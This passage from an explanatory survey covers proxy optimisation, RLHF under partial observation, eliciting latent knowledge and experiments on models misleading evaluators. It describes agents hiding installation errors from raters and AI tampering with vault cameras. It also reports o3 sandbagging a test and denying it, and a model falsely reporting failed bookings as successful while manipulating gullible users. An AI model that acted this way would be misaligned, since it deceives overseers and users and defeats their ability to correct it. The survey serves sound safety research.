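The requirement is looser if some states have a true value of 1. A *g* that agrees with *f* about a perfect state gives it the top score, so an optimiser might settle there. To be catastrophic under every optimiser, *g* must lower the score of every perfect state and raise the score of a terrible one. If *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic *g* can pass only when β is at least (number of perfect states + 1)/|*X*|. With 100 perfect states among 1,000, the researchers could exclude every catastrophic *g* while allowing disagreement on up to 10% of states.

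Optimising *g* can cause a disaster even when *g* does not count as catastrophic. Suppose *g* agrees with *f* on all 1,000 states except one disaster, which it rates at 1. That disaster ties with the 100 perfect states, so *g* does not count as catastrophic, but an optimiser that chose uniformly at random among the 101 tied states would pick the disaster about 1% of the time.

The result also depends on the scale having a maximum. If *g* could assign any number, a single error could give the disaster a higher score than every perfect state, so perfect states would offer no protection.

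### Continuous worlds

Cross and colleagues also consider a world whose state is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube, which could record the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. Both *f* and *g* are continuous, and each takes every value from 0 to 1. The researchers sample states from some probability density, and *g* passes if the probability that it differs from *f* by more than a tolerance α is less than β. For every *f* and every α and β strictly between 0 and 1, some catastrophic *g* passes.

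A one-dimensional case shows how. Let *f(x)* = *x*, so that the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, and suppose the researchers sample uniformly with α = 0.02 and β = 0.001. Let *g* equal *f*, except that values below 0.01 are raised to 0.01 and values above 0.99 are lowered to 0.99. *g* also has a spike of width 0.0003 that reaches 1 at the worst state and, because it must also reach 0, a dip of total width 0.0006 somewhere in the middle. The functions differ by more than 0.01 on less than 0.1% of the line, but the agent's only favourite state is the worst one, and a thinner spike would have the same effect under a stricter test.

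Always sampling the worst state would exclude fully catastrophic functions, but it would not exclude a spike beside that state. A limit on how steeply values can change would do more, at least in a small world. Suppose neither function can change by more than 2 per unit of distance, and α is 0.1. A *g* that gives 1 to a state worth 0 must then be wrong by more than 0.1 at every state within a distance of 0.225. On a line, those states make up at least 22.5% of the total, so a fairly loose test would catch the error. In ten dimensions, they can occupy as little as a billionth of the cube. Smoothness therefore helps only when the world has few degrees of freedom or the researchers know where to look.

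### Proxies that leave something out

Leaving out something that people care about is a more ordinary mistake for an agent to make than a spike at the worst state. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by *L* attributes that people value. Raising any attribute increases true value but also uses more of the limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum level. The system optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

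If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the inspection criteria ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the lowest level of each attribute is 0 and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), for a total of 16. As it increases the proxy score, it might pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the total is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy score there is only 10, and the system can raise it to 14.1 by reducing diversity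 and well-being to 0. The total is then also 14.1, less than the initial 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which this happens in general. For any level of true value, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact, meaning it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Informally, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or bad. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true value down to any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

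Cross and colleagues show that at least one bad *g* can pass a test, whereas this theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute. The theorem is therefore more worrying for anyone who knows their criteria are incomplete, although it depends heavily on the proviso about how far an omitted attribute can fall.

### Neth's criticism

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted features end up at their lowest levels, but argues that compactness does not explain why this is bad. In his example, true value is the sum of two goods, *x* and *y*, such as happiness and beauty. Both are at least 0, and a state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both goods at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises only *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, for a total of 4.25.

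If the world starts at (3, 3), its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the incomplete proxy leaves people slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, but it guarantees harm only if *y* can fall far enough, and here *y* cannot go below 0.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. It cannot hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, because every feasible state is then above some level of value, and the set of feasible states is unbounded if one ignores the lower limits on the attributes. Yet a system can still do harm in such a world. For example, squeezing the total *x* + *y* into a scale from 0 to 1 makes compactness fail, but it changes neither the best state nor the state that the proxy selects.

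He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its lowest level, in which case maximising the proxy cannot produce a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

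These conditions also require less of true value. Actual Balance requires only that states can be ordered from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that there is a fact about which states are best. Someone who doubts that goodness comes in exact amounts could accept either condition.

Neth compares two losses to decide whether a proxy is worth using. Using *x* alone loses 2.40 relative to the best feasible state, so it would be worth sacrificing up to 2.40 in value to find and maximise true value instead. Relative to doing nothing, the loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 starting from (2, 2).

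Neth's version of the result also applies when the proxy tracks something people don't value at all but which usually accompanies what they do value. In Armstrong's marketing world, for example, the proxy is how happy people look and the omitted feature is how happy they are. Actual happiness then falls to its minimum if the optimiser can trade it for the appearance of happiness.

### The right features in the wrong proportions

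Including every feature does not remove the problem. In the third model from Cross and colleagues, both *f* and *g* rise with every attribute that people care about, but they may weigh the attributes differently. Optimising *g* then leads to the frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Any point on the frontier could be optimal for some such *g*, so if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic *g* exists exactly when some frontier point has a true value of η or less. Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

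In Neth's feasible set, the worst points on the frontier are the corners, which are worth 4.25. Wrong weights can therefore do as much damage as leaving *y* out, but only if they are very wrong. The table shows where an agent ends up if it maximises *x* + *wy* when the correct value of *w* is 1.

| Weight on *y* | Final state (*x*, *y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
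| 1/4 | (4.00, 2.00) | 6.00 |
| 1/10 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
| 1/20 | (4.25, 0.00) | 4.25 |

An agent that undervalues *y* by half loses less than 3% of the best possible value. Value is not very fragile in this world because each additional unit of one good means giving up more of the other, so even a small concern for *y* secures some of it. If the rate of exchange between the two goods were constant, an agent with slightly wrong weights could put everything into one of them. Driving true value to its minimum with such a *g* requires a feasible state that is neither better nor worse than any other in every respect, and Cross and colleagues consider worlds like that rather unnatural.

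### Correcting the system along the way

These failures occur when a system is left to pursue a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system has to keep the omitted attributes at their present levels, any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true value. In Neth's example, a system that starts at (3, 3) and has to leave *y* unchanged would stop when *x* reaches 3.58, raising the total from 6 to 6.58. Starting from (2, 2), it would raise the total from 4 to 6. But the system would have to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be difficult.

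They also let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone intervenes. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the system off immediately. Replacement works better if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the intervals. People can then keep choosing the attributes that currently contribute most to true value per unit of resource, and each step improves the outcome until the leading attributes contribute equally. If the system also holds all attributes outside the proxy constant, a proxy made of the most and least important attributes at each step leads to the best feasible state.

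This replaces a complete description of value with a long series of local judgements about it. Neth doubts that people could make those judgements, because they would need to measure every attribute and know how much each currently contributes to value. People who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

He considers a less demanding policy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and building a better one. People would only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to tell, because some harms appear late and others have nothing to do with the system. The policy also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

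### Which errors are likely to occur

Cross and colleagues say their theorems show only that catastrophic functions can pass, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the function with a spike unnatural and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the functions that training produces. They suggest one that favours simple functions, since there is some evidence that machine learning does so, but the probabilities would depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

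As a crude model, suppose the railway agent has exactly one wrong value, at a random setting, and that value is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the crash only if the wrong value is at the crash setting and exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. In another 22.5% of cases, the agent makes one train turn unnecessarily. In the remaining 75%, it still chooses the best setting.

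The prospects are worse in a larger world with the same rate of error. An agent that is wrong about 0.1% of a million states misjudges 1,000 of them. If the best true value is again 0.9 and the errors are random, about 100 of the mistaken estimates will exceed it, so the agent's favourite state is almost certainly a mistake. But the mistake is random, so the state is likely to be about as good as a typical one, not as bad as the worst. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal, and notes that how bad the result is depends on how one values a random universe. Yudkowsky would expect such a universe to contain nothing of value, while someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering might find it acceptable.

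A tendency towards simple functions would make isolated spikes less likely, but it wouldn't prevent omissions, because a function that ignores an attribute can easily be simpler than one that includes it. Omission therefore seems the most likely of the errors in these models to arise in practice.

### Optimisation without limit

The definition of catastrophe concerns what happens as *k* goes to infinity. One optimiser that fits the definition gives each state a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(*kg(x)*). In an example with a million states that start out equally likely, half are worth 0.9, one is a disaster worth 0, and the rest are worth 0.4. The function *g* matches *f* except that it rates the disaster at 1.

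The average true value is 0.65 at the start and almost 0.90 when *k* is 20. The probability of the disaster reaches one half only when *k* is about 131, and by *k* = 200 the average true value is close to zero. So this *g* is catastrophic by definition, but an agent that stopped anywhere within a wide range of *k* would have done almost as much good as possible. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-rated options.

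### Testing the agent's favourite state

A proxy condition based on the rate of disagreement counts a mistake about a minor delay the same as a mistake about the crash. It also ignores which outcome the agent is pursuing. In the railway example, researchers could reject the bad agent by finding out which setting it ranks highest. They would need to know the true value of only that setting, rather than all four.

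This weakens the theorems' support for Armstrong's conclusion. Recognising that a particular outcome is terrible can take far less knowledge than describing value in full, so a test could be reliable without containing anything close to *f*. However, the researchers would have to search as thoroughly as the agent eventually will, and then judge the result correctly. The railway researchers can judge it correctly because they can recognise a crash, but Armstrong's inspector has to judge a future that scored highly partly because of how it looks to an inspector.

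## When the optimiser controls what the inspector sees

The railway researchers know that a crash is terrible, but they would still approve one if the camera at the junction showed both trains passing safely. Their values would be sound and their verdict wrong, because a verdict depends on what the inspector believes has happened. The world is in some state *s*, which produces an observation *O(s)*, such as a video or a log file. From the observation the inspector forms a belief about the state, and then judges the states they consider possible. If *B(s′ | o)* is the probability they give to state *s′* after observing *o*, the verdict is

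*I(s)* = Σ *B(s′ | O(s))* × *V(s′)*

where the sum runs over all states *s′*. The inspector uses the true value function *V*, which stays fixed here, although an optimiser might change what people want as well. An optimiser can raise the verdict by bringing about a better state, but also by bringing about a state that merely looks like a better one.

### Feedback on partial observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies this picture to RLHF, where raters can miss relevant information. For example, when a chat assistant searches the web, the user who rates its answer doesn't see all the material it found. Earlier analyses had assumed that raters see everything relevant.

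Lang and colleagues assume that a rater compares outcomes by applying the usual probability rule to *I* instead of *V*. Ordinary RLHF treats the choices as if the rater had seen the actual states. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns *I* up to a constant and trains the system to maximise it.

The rater overestimates a state by *E⁺* = max(0, *I* − *V*) and underestimates it by *E⁻* = max(0, *V* − *I*). Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which is normally the truly best one:

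- In deceptive inflation, a policy increases the average overestimation and gets a higher average verdict.
- In overjustification, a policy reduces the average underestimation but has a lower true value.

Overjustification is harder to recognise as a failure, because the rater ends up better informed. In the paper's example, a doctoral student meets an adviser for an hour each week and could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes. If the student spends the whole hour explaining it, the adviser learns more about the work, but the two have no time left to plan what comes next.

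Their main theorem shows that this kind of training can go wrong only in these ways. If the policy that RLHF prefers has a higher average verdict but a lower average value than the best policy, its average *I* − *V* must be higher. Since *I* − *V* always equals *E⁺* − *E⁻*, either overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has fallen, which is overjustification. The argument relies on little more than this identity, so it applies very generally, but it doesn't indicate how large the loss will be. It also doesn't assume any intention to deceive, since training can select a policy for the false beliefs it causes even if nothing in the system represents those beliefs.

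### An installation log

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

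If the log ends after the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks both equally likely. A run that stopped there has a true value of 1, and a run with a hidden failure has a true value of −5, so the rater gives this log the average, −2. A failure that appears in the log scores −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the true value by 1 and raises the rater's score by 2.

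The table shows each policy's average results for a trusting rater when the installation is fairly likely to succeed, and for a suspicious rater when it is likely to fail.

| After installing the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Verdict | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
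| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the rater is trusting, the agent should install CUDA openly, but RLHF trains it to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation is 1.5. The incentive to hide errors would disappear only if the rater were more than 83% sure that the agent had hidden a failure when the log ends after the drivers.

The rater's estimate of 50% may have been reasonable for an agent that sometimes stops early. Once the agent always attempts the installation and hides its failures, every such log comes from a failed installation, so the correct estimate is 100%. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge it correctly on average, even without observing anything, but real raters must give feedback before they know what policy it will produce.

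More suspicion does not solve the problem. With the suspicious rater, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the resulting log looks like a concealed failure. RLHF instead leads to overjustification, where the agent makes an open attempt that fails nine times out of ten because the attempt shows that it is hiding nothing. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Below 83% suspicion the agent hides its errors, and above 83% it makes the pointless open attempt.

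Lang and colleagues also trained small agents on a simulated rater's choices. They set the chance of success at 50% and varied the level of suspicion and the penalty for concealment. The agents switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

### What unlimited feedback can reveal

Developers who try to correct for the rater's limited view can learn only the average value of the states that the rater considers possible after each observation. This is true even if they know exactly what the rater would believe after every possible observation and can collect unlimited comparisons.

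Let the function *G* give the true return, or total value, of each sequence of states, and let **B** be the matrix of the rater's beliefs. The feedback depends on *G* only through the product **B***G*. Adding a function *G′* to *G* changes none of the rater's choices if **B***G′* = 0. Lang and colleagues also require *G′* to be a sum of rewards for individual states, as *G* is. They prove that the feedback determines the true return up to a constant exactly when the only such *G′* is zero. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, however much feedback the rater gives.

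The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both kinds of success are actually worth 10. But a rater who thinks them equally likely would make the same choices if success were worth −90 with normal logging and 110 with error messages suppressed, since the average is still 10. A system that adopted the second set of values would hide its errors even if its model of the rater's beliefs were perfect.

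In another example, the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematical library. By default, the log records a NumPy installation only if it fails, so a successful installation looks the same as stopping after Python. However, the value of stopping can be worked out from other logs. Comparing an empty log with one in which NumPy fails immediately gives the penalty for a failure. Adding that penalty back to the value of a run in which Python succeeds and NumPy fails gives the value of stopping after Python. Only the value of a successful NumPy installation is then unknown, and it can be calculated from the rater's score for the ambiguous log.

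Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF chose a worse policy in all four, while the version that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory left the answer ambiguous. They also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. A developer can therefore use an imperfect model of the rater, but needs observations that distinguish the outcomes that matter.

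### Modelling the rater's beliefs

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not form probabilities over every possible sequence of states in a computer, let alone in the world. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about a smaller set of features. In this model, a person values behaviour by adding up its features, each weighted by how much they like or dislike it. Their feedback applies the same weights to the features they believe are present.

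The first example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that these people thought the hand had grasped it, they can treat the approval as evidence that people want grasping, instead of rewarding the hand for being in front of the ball.

This works only if people's beliefs vary enough. Suppose a rater gives a program 10 points for working and takes away 6 for a hidden error. If the rater never suspects hidden errors, every program that seems to work gets 10 and every other program gets 0, so the scores don't reveal the penalty. Showing the rater a working program and pointing out its hidden error would reveal it, because the score would be 4. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity. They prove that this holds if the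 rater's beliefs across all observations linearly span the combinations of features that can occur. Their framework lets developers use simulated situations for this purpose.

Nobody can list the features that a person uses, so Lang and Forré also relax the requirement of an exact model. A substitute with different features can replace the true model if it is complete and can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building the substitute from a large general-purpose AI model, because researchers can already translate some of the internal features of such models into concepts that people understand. This is a preliminary proposal for others to test. An optimiser could also misuse an accurate model of what people will believe by using it to choose what to show them.

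### The guarded vault

Developers could try to get the missing facts from the AI system instead of modelling what the inspector fails to see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this as the problem of training a system to report what it knows about events that people can't observe. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery.

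The vault's AI contains a predictor, which takes a camera feed and a possible action sequence and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and developers train another model to imitate the ratings. The AI then searches for the actions with the best predicted rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them only by the video. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

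To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The simplest way to train the reporter is on cases that people fully understand, perhaps because a weaker AI was operating the vault, and hope the reporter will answer equally well in harder cases.

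Two kinds of reporter would get perfect marks in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from it. If someone steals the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

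Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. Suppose people get 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, always because something in the video misled them in a predictable way. A human simulator can match all 10,000 answers, so it scores better in training than the direct translator, which matches only 9,900.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes these arguments precise. It defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it reports what is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. A sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so one might reward correct answers and expect honesty to follow.

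They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally gives the answers the evaluator would give. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training can still produce such an agent if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. For example, suppose an engineer correctly labels ordinary programs as working or faulty. An agent trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether programs work or what the engineer would write, and the two predictions would differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

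The paper's title is broader than this second result, which covers only training strategies that are indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. Such a strategy may produce a dishonest agent, but the result doesn't establish how often. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that examine an agent's internal workings or favour honest agents in some other way. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that even the simplest training would produce a direct translator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. But they wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy for which they could describe a plausible failure.

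### Training strategies and their counterexamples

One strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator finds weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives wrong answers in training, and a direct translator does better.

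The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This observer recognises every trick the operator could have used, so the reporter matches the labels as well as the direct translator does. But the vault's AI might exploit some effect in the camera's transistors that no person understands. The simulated observer would miss this tampering, which the direct translator would report.

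Christiano and colleagues considered using AI assistants to extend human knowledge, for instance through debate between AI systems, so that operators could devise and label more sophisticated tricks. However, ordinary machine learning may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. Even assisted operators with a similar amount of computation might not understand everything the predictor has learned, and a reporter could simulate the best-informed human observer instead of translating what the predictor knows.

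Another strategy uses the order of the predictor's calculations. If the predictor works through events roughly in the order they happen, it represents a theft before it represents the final frames of the video. A direct translator can answer as soon as the theft is represented, whereas a human simulator has to wait for the final frames in case one of them reveals the theft. Suppose the predictor represents the theft after 200 steps and the last frame after 300. Developers could penalise the reporter for each of the predictor's steps it relies on and for its own calculations, so that the direct translator would receive a smaller penalty.

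A competent robber might first tamper with the camera and then steal the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. The tampering appears after 100 steps. By then the predictor has determined that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter could stop there and answer that the diamond is safe. More generally, it could stop as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. In training, where people's beliefs are correct, this shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy and may save steps. The penalty on steps therefore favours a reporter that is wrong about the thefts that tampering hides.

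According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 further proposals in an open competition and paid $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. ARC gave the prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had listed so far, and new counterexamples followed. Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem was hard. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024, and Friedl and colleagues offer no solution.

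### Detecting tampered measurements

Adding more cameras can make tampering much harder in practice, especially if they watch one another or the AI doesn't know where they are. Christiano and colleagues still regard this as an unstable arrangement, in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Extra sensors could also help in training by providing evidence that the human simulator ignores. But a post from the Alignment Research Center describes how a reporter could adapt by predicting every sensor's reading and giving the answer a person would infer from them all. This may require little more computation than predicting one camera. Even if the sensors were hidden, the AI might notice them or infer their positions from the developers' earlier actions. If the reporter was unsure whether a sensor existed, it could include the reading that sensor would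 have given.

Inconsistencies between the reporter's answers are another possible sign of tampering. For example, thieves might hide a series of robberies by raising a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, twice as fast each time. The camera catches the screen moving in the first nine robberies, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way. A human simulator would report the first nine thefts but answer that the diamond was safe in the tenth.

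Developers could penalise sudden changes like this one, but they would need a way to tell when two situations are similar. One option is to compare the predictor's internal states, though these may not change smoothly with the world. If the predictor stored its information as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change its internal state, even though the situation described would be very different. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly and would be penalised for it.

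### Recent tests with language models

Recent experiments test whether an outsider can extract information that an existing model withholds, and leave aside what training produces in the worst case. Asking the model is not always enough. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which o3, an OpenAI model, deliberately did badly on a fictional test of its capabilities and then denied it.

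*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) defines secret knowledge as something a model knows but doesn't put into words by default. The experimenters take models that keep a secret, apply an extraction technique, and have a second language model, the auditor, guess the secret. They can score the guess objectively because they already know the secret. They published their models and code so that others could compare techniques.

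*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses two language models that their developers had censored, so the experimenters did not have to create the secrets. They compiled a list of facts from GPT-4.1-mini and asked the censored models questions about them. They scored each response for honesty and counted how many of the listed facts it mentioned. They also pooled ten responses to each question to measure how much an auditor could learn by asking repeatedly. GPT-4.1-mini's own answers served as the upper bound. Letting the censored models reason before answering did not significantly change their honesty.

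The two ways of scoring can give quite different results. If a fact appears in 10% of independent responses, a single response will usually omit it, but ten responses will include it at least once about 65% of the time. The auditor may also collect more falsehoods and have to tell them apart from the facts. The experimenters can do this because they have a list to check against, although the list comes from a model and can be wrong.

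These experiments are closer to an interrogation than to the vault. They can show that a technique recovers information people already have, which is a reasonable first requirement, but not that it would recover a fact no person could check. A technique that recovers censored history might fail when the relevant fact has no counterpart in human concepts. Friedl and colleagues call for tests of this harder kind of generalisation, and for more benchmarks like those Roger and colleagues published in 2023 for detecting measurement tampering.

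### When a search uses the report

The vault's developers would reject any plan for which the reporter indicated tampering. Its answers would therefore become part of the inspection criteria, and the search would select plans that received favourable answers.

Even a reporter that detects 99.9% of tampering would let through about ten of every 10,000 tampering plans. The search will choose one of those ten if its staged video gets a better rating than video of a real defence of the diamond, which might show a damaged door or a few seconds of darkness. A human simulator is worse because it misses all the tampering that would fool a person. Christiano and colleagues observe that the AI would have the same incentive to tamper as before.

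A perfect direct translator would remove that incentive, but it would report only the predictor's conclusions, which can be wrong. A wide search could then find plans that lose the diamond even though the predictor forecasts that it will stay in the vault, and the translator would accurately report that false forecast.

Further training can also break a direct translator, which has to know where and how the predictor represents each fact. Christiano and colleagues note that many changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish, whereas a human simulator would keep working because it needs only the predicted video. Developers would therefore have to recheck the reporter after each round of training, using cases where they already know whether the diamond is there, especially if they reward the whole system for favourable reports.

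## What training on human approval has done in experiments and in use

Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves leave out the mistakes that human raters make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured those mistakes directly. Human evaluators judged language models' outputs from before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers, and the study compared their verdicts with the truth.

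In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all of them.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about reading passages. The other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

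For the final comparison, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether the model produced an output before or after training. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
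|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise means that wrong outputs became more convincing. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

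The error rate rose for at least 71% of the individual evaluators in every case, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result. People did not try less hard either, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

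### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the reading experiment, but report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that its code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length during training. GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of the examples, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the answers and the argument, not the passage, so training could reward an argument for sounding right with little check on whether it was. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

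With the original settings, Chandna and colleagues again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

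Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, arguing that real evaluators often cannot check everything either. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentions the omission, and that a developer who found it in a production system would treat it as a serious bug.

The replication covers only one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model. The evaluators' error rates are still evidence, because the evaluators did have the passage and approved more wrong answers after training than before.

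Together, the two papers support a narrower claim than the one in the original title. Training made wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor its reward model was likely to identify the right one. Once both could identify it, the model scored better by answering correctly.

### Feedback from users

A paid rater usually judges a conversation between other parties, so the model learns little about the person whose approval it needs. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has just told the model about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might do with that information. (The Carroll who co-led this work also advised on the replication.)

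Williams and colleagues started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers in four kinds of conversation: therapy-style talk, help with bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards answers rated thumbs up and away from those rated thumbs down.

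When every simulated user rewarded bad conduct, the model learned it within a few rounds and behaved more extremely as training continued. In the booking conversations, for instance, it learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Users are unlikely to all reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who would do so in the therapy conversations. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to respond harmfully to them while answering everyone else appropriately.

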